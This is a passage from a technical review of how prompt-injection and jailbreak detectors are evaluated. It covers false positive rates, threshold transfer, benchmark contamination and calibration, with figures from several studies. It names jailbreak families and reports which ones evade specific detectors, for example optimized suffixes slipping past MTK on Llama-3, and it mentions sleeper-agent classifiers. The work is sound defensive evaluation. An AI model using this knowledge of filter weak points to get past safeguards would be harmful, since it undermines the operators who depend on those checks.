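Carlini and colleagues also tested a simple, well-known attack on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time on average, but its detection rate was zero at a 0.1% FPR. AUROC can hide such a failure because more than half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%, which are useless in practice. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, and optionally the detection rate at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. That became the convention in the field, according to *LeakBoost* (2026), which keeps AUROC only as a supplementary figure.

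The argument only partly applies to injection detectors. A privacy attack that exposes one person in 1,000 with certainty does harm, but an injection detector that catches one attack in 1,000 is useless, even with no false alarms. Injection detectors need a low FPR because nearly all the text they process is harmless.

### The PromptShield benchmark

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for injection detectors and trained their own detector. The benchmark separates conversational data from application-structured data. Conversational data is what people type directly into a chatbot, and the researchers treat all of it as free of injections because people are unlikely to attack themselves. Application-structured data comes from software that combines a fixed instruction, such as "summarize this passage", with text from elsewhere, and an attacker can hide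 instructions in that text.

A company with a single application needs a detector only for application data, but a model provider that screens all its traffic must also avoid flagging a vast number of ordinary conversations. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, so they tested at four lower false positive rates. The evaluation used about 24,000 samples.

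| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, small | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
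| PromptShield, large | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Most of the zeros occur because no threshold below the maximum score gives an FPR that low. The small PromptShield detector caught 31.5% of attacks at 0.1% FPR but had no usable threshold at 0.05%, which could not be inferred from its AUROC of 0.976.

Among the older detectors, PromptGuard has the best AUROC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at false positive rates of 1% and 0.5%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false positive rates, although their own figures show PromptGuard catching more at 0.1%.

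PromptShield had an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it on the benchmark's training data, which includes the same kinds of attack with different wording. Size explains part of the large version's lead, but the small version is the same size as InjecGuard and still caught twice as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The figures at 0.05% are rough because that rate allows at most 12 false positives in 24,000 samples. Jacob and colleagues also set every detector's threshold on the evaluation data. They regret this and advise other researchers to use separate data.

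In another experiment, PromptShield set a detector's threshold for a 1% FPR on application data and then applied it to conversations, where the FPR was 1.6%. For a version trained without conversations, it was 2.2%. With the threshold set for a 0.05% FPR, the first version flagged 0.06% of conversations and the version trained without them flagged 0.32%. However, the version trained without conversations caught 70.9% of attacks at that threshold, compared with 53.7% for the first. A company with one application might therefore prefer it, while a provider would probably want the version trained with conversations.

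### When the limit changes the ranking

How detectors rank can depend on the FPR at which they are compared. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a study from the University of Nottingham, compared several detectors at three FPR limits. The detectors included RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are language models that the researchers trained as classifiers, and TF-IDF, a much simpler method that weighs words and word pairs by how often they occur.

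| Test data | Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | RoBERTa | 0.982 | 55.1% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| Similar to the training data | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious wording | TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious wording | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

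On the prompts with suspicious wording, DeBERTa catches more attacks at a 1% false positive limit, and TF-IDF catches more at 10%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The first test has only 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allows no false positives. The second has 339, so the same limit allows three. The figures are averages over three training runs, and DeBERTa's 60.0% has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

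The choice of test data can affect a detector's measured performance more than the FPR limit does. When the harmless prompts had suspicious wording, LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool, caught none of the attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. On a larger set of ordinary injections, it caught 33.3% at a 5% FPR, more than the study's leading models did.

### Is AUROC still worth reporting?

Like injection detectors, classifiers for deception or sabotage by an AI model look for behavior that should be rare but could matter a great deal if missed even once. Anthropic built classifiers to detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when they see a particular trigger. The classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, a range in which it is hard to tell which classifier is better. One of them caught 96.8% of cases at a 5% FPR, 89.5% at 1% and 25.6% at 0.1%. Publishing all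 three rates, with the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, would let later researchers show an improvement at 0.1% FPR that would barely change the AUROC.

AUROC is still useful as a secondary figure. It uses every score in the test, whereas the detection rate at a 1% FPR can depend on the scores of three or four harmless prompts. It also prevents developers from picking the one FPR limit at which their own detector beats the others. Shire and Kim use it to compare how well detectors rank inputs when their thresholds come from different procedures.

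AUROC can also help show whether a fault lies in the threshold or the model. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC was at least 0.9996 on emails of 100 to 500 words and 0.9978 on texts of 2,000 words. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, its FPR rose as texts got longer. The detector still nearly always ranked attacks above harmless texts, so the developers needed to change the threshold rather than retrain the model.

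*LeakBoost* offers a compromise, the partial AUROC, which measures the area under the ROC curve only at low false positive rates. This should be steadier than the detection rate at a single threshold, but an operator would still need the detection rate at the threshold in use.

### One threshold for 16 benchmarks

Researchers who test a detector on several datasets can also make it look better by choosing a new threshold for each. Suppose harmless emails score up to 0.3 and malicious ones 0.4 to 0.6, while harmless source code scores up to 0.7 and malicious code above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.35 for emails and 0.75 for code, the detector makes no mistakes. A customer who can't tell emails from code in advance has to use one threshold for both, and can't get this result. At 0.35 the detector may flag a lot of harmless code, and at 0.75 it misses every malicious email.

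Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tried to avoid this in *GATE AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector, Gate. They used one threshold for 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples in total. Among thresholds with an overall FPR of at most 1%, they chose the one with the best F1.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | F1 | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 with FPR of at most 1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
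| Best F1 with no limit | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

Choosing by F1 alone would have led to the second threshold. In a million messages with 1,000 attacks, that threshold would catch 35 more attacks than the first and raise about 32,000 more false alarms. False alarms have especially little effect on F1 here because about 73% of the samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 84%.

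As in NIST's face recognition tests, the same threshold produced different error rates on different data. Gate's FPR was 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, and 1.4% on another harmless set.

Comparing Gate with its competitors was also difficult because each had published results at a different FPR. Where a competitor had published its FPR on a dataset, Goehausen and Sousa reset Gate's threshold to match it. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, since neither detector gains by raising more false alarms. But it again gives Gate a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen on the same samples used to score it. The researchers acknowledge that this slightly overstates Gate's results.

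On BIPIA, a set of 125 samples, Gate's F1 rose from 80.2% at the shared threshold to 91.9% at a threshold chosen for that dataset. This moved it from 7.8 points behind the best competitor to 3.9 points ahead. Goehausen and Sousa include these matched comparisons only if the new threshold improves Gate's result, except for comparisons with Lakera Guard, the commercial rival they examine most closely.

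Choosing a threshold on a small test set can inflate results even when there is only one dataset, because the threshold that scores best may do so partly by luck. Neves and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that built GuardNet, reported an F1 of 0.77 on 50 test examples at the default threshold of 0.5. Trying other thresholds on the same examples raised it to 0.92. On 200 new examples, the best F1 was 0.714, with 53% of the harmless prompts flagged. The new examples may have been harder, so the choice of threshold may not explain the whole drop, but the researchers warn against tuning on test data.

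### What a 1% false positive rate leaves out

Some companies now publish detection rates at a 1% FPR. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a tool that checks an agent's actions, gives results for several models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contain attacks. At a 1% FPR, the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, detected 98.6% of attacks. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano detected none at the same FPR, although its AUROC was 0.943.

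The detection rate of zero at an FPR of 1% makes gpt-4.1-nano look worse than it is. OpenAI also reports that the model's precision is 98.2% when it catches 80% of attacks. With 500 attacks and 500 harmless conversations, this works out to about seven false positives, or an FPR of 1.5%. Detection therefore jumps from zero to 80% between an FPR of 1% and 1.5%, probably because the model gives many conversations the same high score. A report that gave only one of these two results would make the model seem either useless or quite good.

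OpenAI's example configuration has a threshold of 0.7, but the documentation gives neither the error rates at 0.7 nor the threshold that produced the 1% FPR, so a developer who copies the example doesn't know its operating point. A standard value isn't a safe guess either. Jacob and colleagues had to raise PromptGuard's threshold to 0.99988 to get an FPR of about 1%, and at 0.999 it was still 1.8%. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes a threshold of 0.5 as common practice for safety classifiers but found that two models had their highest F1 at thresholds near 0.1.

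A 1% FPR also means little without a description of the harmless data. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% FPR on Meta's own tests, compared with 12.8% on PromptShield's. Shire and Kim trained a simple detector that, at a single threshold, flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts and 25% of 250 harmless legal ones. Lakera advertises an FPR as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to Goehausen and Sousa, that figure comes from an internal benchmark with settings tuned for each customer, and other researchers measured 12.4% and 17.4% on two public sets of harmless prompts.

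Even on the right data, 1% may be too high. Goehausen and Sousa chose it as roughly the rate above which users start to ignore or bypass a detector. But a customer with 100 messages a day would get one false alarm, while a provider with a million would get 10,000. Applying the large PromptShield detector's results to a million messages with 1,000 attacks gives these figures:

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
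|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

Lowering the false positive limit from 1% to 0.1% adds 295 missed attacks and removes 8,991 false alarms, or about 30 for each added miss. The 1% limit is better only if a missed attack is worse than about 30 false alarms.

False alarms add up over a long document, as they do over a long agent session. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* considers a detector that splits a 2,000-word document into 402 windows and flags the document if it flags any window. If errors were independent, a 1% FPR per window would become 98% per document. The true rate is probably lower because neighboring windows must overlap heavily. The developer therefore has to measure it on whole documents.

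## Fifteen injection detectors tested inside agents

An injection detector inside an agent mostly reads tool outputs, such as database records, lists and short confirmations. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 scores each new tool output and the software replaces any flagged output with a notice. The agent must then continue without the information, so one false alarm can make the whole task fail.

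In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors on text of this kind. In one task, a user asks a banking agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns the message "Password updated." A detector called PIGuard scores that message 1.00, the highest possible score.

### Outputs that are harmless by construction

To measure false positives, a tester needs tool outputs that are certainly harmless. Liu got them from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task, so Liu could run the tasks without a language model:

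1. Run the correct calls in the original environment and record what the tools return. Nobody has planted anything, so every output is harmless. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.
2. Plant attack text where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and run the same calls again.
3. Compare each output with its clean version. An output that has changed contains an injection, and one that hasn't is harmless.

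AgentDojo has built-in places for attacks. τ-bench has none, so Liu put them in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

Liu first labeled the outputs by searching each one for the attack text. AgentDojo rearranges the line breaks in long text, so the search found no match for one common attack and labeled every output containing it as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

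### Flagged outputs and stopped tasks

Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. These are the results for seven of the detectors at their default threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
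| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs but stops 59.8% of the tasks, because a task has 3.5 outputs on average. The formula for false alarms in a session predicts about 71%. The real figure is lower partly because some tasks get several false alarms.

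Which detector looks worse depends on whether the count is of outputs or tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flags more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 (about 108 versus about 102) but stops fewer tasks (52 versus 67). A customer who compared only the rates per output would pick ProtectAI v2, which interrupts more tasks.

An agent may still complete a task that this count records as stopped. For example, an agent that receives a notice in place of "Password updated." might still pay the bill.

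In other ways the test may overstate how well the detectors work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks like AgentDojo rarely contain harmless instructions, although real web pages contain many, such as a request to log in before paying. They built 60 tasks in which the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction. With ProtectAI's detector or PIGuard, agents completed almost none of the tasks. Several of these researchers also developed PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

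Detectors' false positive rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of their rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs. If the outputs are independent, the rule of 3 puts its false positive rate below about 0.9%. But they come from only 97 tasks, and outputs from the same tool look alike. If each task counts as one trial, the result shows only that the detector stops fewer than about 3% of such tasks. There may be fewer than 97 independent trials, since the tasks share four simulated environments.

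### The same detectors at a 1% false positive rate

At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard's error rates vary widely with the text it screens. On BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code, PIGuard catches 92.6% of injections and flags 0.2% of harmless inputs. On AgentDojo, it catches 73.1% of injections and flags 20.0% of harmless inputs.

To compare the detectors on equal terms, Liu also set a separate threshold for each one on each benchmark, so that every detector flagged 1% of that benchmark's harmless inputs.

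| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

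PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, it detects 73.1% of injections at a threshold that also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs. When the threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate, it detects only 2.1%.

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of detectors in the same order, and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these differs significantly from zero, but with only fifteen detectors the study could easily miss a moderate correlation.

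At the default threshold, the correlation between false positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67. A detector that flags more harmless outputs than another on AgentDojo will therefore probably do so on τ-bench too. The rates themselves are less consistent. Prismor's was 6.5% on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1's was 31.9% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench.

The detection rates at the 1% false-alarm limit need some caution, because Liu chose each threshold on the evaluation data and seems to have had fewer distinct harmless outputs than the total suggests. The AgentDojo test has 585 harmless outputs and three attack templates, and the published rates fit 195 different outputs counted three times each. One false alarm among 195 outputs is 0.5% and two are just over 1%, so the limit allows only one, and a single odd output can move the threshold a long way.

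That may explain an unstable result for Llama-3.1-8B, one of two general-purpose language models that Liu tried as detectors. Liu gave each model the user's request and a tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes the wide interval to a few harmless outputs with high scores.

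The 195 outputs are also the ones that the planted text did not change, so they contain little or no text from outsiders. By calculation from the published percentages, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 20% of them, and about 42% of the other 144 outputs before Liu planted anything in those. A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the 195 would probably give a higher rate on everything the agent reads.

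### What the detectors had already seen

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu searched it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. It contained none of the attacks in the other half, which Liu used for the main test. But both halves come from the same source, and their attacks are embedded in the same kinds of email and table, so the test inputs resembled PIGuard's training data.

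For the τ-bench test, Liu used 62 attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them as short standalone prompts, but never inside tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The second figure is rough because it covers so few attacks, but training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new.

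By contrast, Liu found no benchmark attack text in the five Horizon-Labs training datasets most likely to contain it. Those datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs in the same form as its training data. This is plausible, but only these two detectors had enough published training data to check, and the search could find only exact copies.

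*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides independent support. Fomin trained simple detectors on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets. On new examples from datasets used in training, AUROC was above 0.99 for all four models. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.92. Leaving out a dataset is the same kind of test as leaving out a species of presentation attack.

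Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could score well by recognizing which dataset an input came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

Mozilla.ai's comparison of open-source detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), had this weakness. It took its attacks from BIPIA's emails and tables and its harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts, so every email and table in the test was an attack. It described PIGuard as effective and "permissive enough to allow benign prompts through".

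The article doesn't report a false positive rate, but readers can calculate one. PIGuard caught 96% of 11,250 email attacks with a precision of 79%, which implies about 2,900 false alarms among 11,248 harmless prompts, or roughly 26%. The rate was the same for the table attacks, where precision was higher (88%) only because there were twice as many attacks.

### When only the format changes

A detector's false positive rate can change with how text is labeled, even if the content stays the same. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name, such as "message". When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and its false positive rate on τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when they were labeled "tool result" instead of "other".

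Shire and Kim reformatted harmless prompts about security by wrapping them in JSON (a common data format), padding them with other text or adding an official-looking opening. ProtectAI v2 flagged 45% of the reformatted prompts, compared with 22% of the full set from which the researchers drew them.

Cleaning up the format is worth doing, but it doesn't fix a detector that ranks attacks badly. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate. A developer who changes how a tool formats its output should also measure the false positive rate again, because a harmless software update could cause the detector to stop more legitimate tasks.

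### A threshold fixed in advance

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds before testing, as an operator has to. For each of three detectors, Biswas scored 399 harmless standalone prompts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. Biswas then applied them unchanged to five sets of inputs, the first of which included the prompts used to set them.

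Each cell gives the miss rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Inputs | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injections | 55%, 1% | 53%, 1% | 84%, 1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14%, 1% | 1%, 17% | 8%, 20% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65%, 40% | 22%, 15% | 90%, 3% |
| Hidden instructions that change how the model answers | 69%, 40% | 69%, 15% | 97%, 3% |
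| Harmless prompts with words typical of injections | no attacks, 46% | no attacks, 19% | no attacks, 13% |

The thresholds transferred badly, for both false alarms and missed attacks. ProtectAI v2 was set to flag 1% of harmless inputs but flagged 40% of harmless documents, and it still missed more attacks in documents than in standalone prompts. The detectors did much better on jailbreaks, which resemble the prompts they were built to catch. The miss rates for hidden scams and misinformation are imprecise because there were only 60 of these attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of them, with a 95% interval of 12% to 33%.

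Biswas gave the documents with hidden instructions to two small open models that had no other defense, and 41% to 43% of the attacks succeeded. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 53% to 68% of these successful attacks.

Resetting the threshold using harmless documents brings the false positive rate back to 1%, but raises the miss rate. ProtectAI v2 then misses 98% of the hidden scams and misinformation and 99% of the instructions that change answers. The larger Prompt Guard 2 misses 68% and 96%, respectively. Both models' scores for attacks overlap too much with their scores for harmless documents for any threshold to separate the two, so the developers would have to change the models.

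For a general-purpose language model that Biswas used as a detector, the problem was the threshold, which was set on standalone prompts and was too strict for documents. The model ranked inputs well on the instructions that change answers, with an AUROC of 0.909. But at that threshold it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of the false positive budget, and missed 80.5% of the attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks within the same budget.

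Biswas and Liu disagree about what counts as an attack. Some BIPIA attacks only ask the model to do an unrelated harmless task, such as recommending a book. Biswas left these out because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. Liu included unrelated tasks and found that almost every detector missed most of them. PIGuard caught 93%, and the next best caught 39%. Some of the low BIPIA figures in Liu's study may therefore reflect a stricter definition of an injection rather than dangerous failures. Benchmark publishers can help by reporting the detection rate for each kind of goal.

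### Near-certain scores on missed attacks

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. This measure, severity, is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score read as the probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, although miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97.

Most of this follows from the low thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas therefore checked the scores themselves. Missed attacks averaged about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

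If an operator blocked inputs that scored above 0.9 and sent those between 0.1 and 0.9 to a person, nearly all of these missed attacks would still pass without review, because their scores are close to zero. Such scores are misleading only if they are read as probabilities. A detector can give attacks near-zero scores and still be useful, as long as harmless inputs score even lower. If attacks scored 0.003 and harmless inputs 0.0003, a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly.

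### How a calibration error of 0.062 can hide 0.907

Expected calibration error is the usual check on whether scores can be read as probabilities. The tester groups inputs with similar scores and, in each group, compares the average score with the share of inputs that are attacks. The error is the average difference, weighted by group size. On documents with hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062, which looks good. The error was 0.907 when Biswas calculated it on the attacks alone.

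A detector that gave every input a score of zero would catch no attacks, but its pooled error would be almost the same as Prompt Guard 2's. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. All 838 inputs would fall into one group with an average score of 0, and 60 of them are attacks, so the pooled error would be 60/838, or 0.072. On the attacks alone, the average score would still be 0 but every input is an attack, so the error would be 1.

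The pooled error looks even better when attacks are rarer. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector that always gives zero has a pooled error of 0.001. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs add at most m/N to the pooled error, so their contribution shrinks toward zero as harmless traffic grows.

The calibration error on attacks alone is also flawed, because it can be high even for a perfectly calibrated detector. If a tenth of the inputs that look a certain way are attacks, the right score for all of them is 0.1, and the error on those attacks is 0.9. A detector that gave every input a score of 1 would have no error on attacks. The error of 0.907 therefore shows that Prompt Guard 2 gave most attacks low scores, but not that its probabilities were wrong. For choosing a threshold, the miss and false positive rates at that threshold are easier to interpret than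 either calibration error.

### What an operator could measure

All the attacks behind these detection rates come from public benchmarks and don't adapt to the detector. Liu treats the rates as upper bounds because an attacker who studies a particular detector would do better. The false positive rates don't depend on the attacker, but both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real tools return longer and messier text.

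An operator can combine the strengths of the two studies by replaying harmless tasks from its own agent. It would set the threshold on half of them and count how many of the other half the detector would stop. To show that the detector stops fewer than 1% of harmless tasks, the operator would need about 300 independent tasks in the second half, with no false alarms. It would have to repeat the check when the agent's harmless traffic changes.

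## Jailbreak detectors moved from curated prompts to real users

Developers of jailbreak filters often set their thresholds on public collections of well-written instructions. Chatbot users write differently, and Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this changes the false positive rate (FPR).

The study tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and 12 families of published jailbreaks. It also tested, for comparison, a simple text filter that measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. Nobody had tailored the jailbreaks to the detectors.

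The study looks most closely at a detector called MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK has a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it ranks the references by their distance from the new prompt and takes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

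r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of malicious references closer than the jth harmless one. If the three nearest harmless references rank first, third and fourth, the m values are 0, 1 and 1, and r is 2.67. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags any prompt whose r changes unusually from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a 5% FPR.

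Of the other three detectors, GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how training on the prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

### From Dolly to ToxicChat

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat. The last two columns below show the average detection rate over the 12 attack families on Llama-2, first with the Dolly threshold and then with one reset on ToxicChat.

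| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, range over four models | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK seems to catch nearly every jailbreak, but it also flags more than a tenth of real users' harmless prompts on every model. Much of its apparent detection rate depends on accepting those extra false alarms.

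The researchers repeated the test on WildChat, a log of ChatGPT conversations. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded the 5% target, one of them only barely, at 5.2%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

Chance doesn't explain most of this. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could raise the measured rate to about 9% when a threshold is set on 200 prompts, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on just as few ToxicChat prompts also gave a lower FPR than setting it on Dolly. Some of the "harmless" WildChat prompts may be attacks, because software assigned the labels, but removing those with obvious jailbreak wording changed little.

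Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so they produce a lower threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, one reason is that 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also come from Dolly. The prompts used to set the threshold were not in the reference bank, but they resembled prompts that were. PIGuard had a similar advantage on BIPIA, which resembled its training data.

Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than Dolly thresholds did, and the reverse was also true, although neither transferred exactly.

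Image filters have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models to label content as safe or unsafe. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on one benchmark's training data. On that benchmark's test data, the average FPR was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on how they calculated the score, but on a second benchmark it was 16.2% to 17.4%.

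Weng and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores to make them better estimates of probability, but this didn't help. The average FPR on the second benchmark was 17.4% for one adjusted score and 19.5% for another. The second benchmark tests judgments of an image and a question together, so the task changed as well as the data. An operator who adds a text box to an image filter would make a similar change.

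### What the reset reveals

With thresholds set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Resetting the thresholds fixed the false alarms but also showed that some attacks almost always get through. The table gives MTK's detection rate after the reset.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus an optimized suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
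| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 12 families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

AUROC was at least 0.85 for each of the five named families on every model, and 0.942 for SAA on Llama-2. Yet SAA gets past the filter on Llama-3 almost every time, which neither the AUROCs nor the averages show. The weak point also differs between models, so a test on one model is a poor guide to another.

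The original SAA figures come from 500 prompts that all make the same harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix, so they are far from 500 independent trials. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made 850 new prompts, each with a different request. MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, about the same as on the original set. Without the suffix, it detected 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix was preventing MTK from detecting requests it would otherwise have caught.

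A missed prompt doesn't always lead to harm, though. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had counted as harmful, only three gave help someone could act on.

At a 1% FPR, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC of all, 0.962, but its detection rate fell from 74.2% at a 5% FPR to 17.4% at 1%. Detectors with similar detection rates at 5% can also differ widely at 1%. On Llama-2, the linear probe and GradSafe caught 70.5% and 69.7% of attacks at 5%, but 36.3% and 22.0% at 1%. With 500 harmless test prompts, a 1% FPR means five false alarms, so the actual FPRs varied from 0.4% to 2.0%.

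### Poor ranking or a poor threshold

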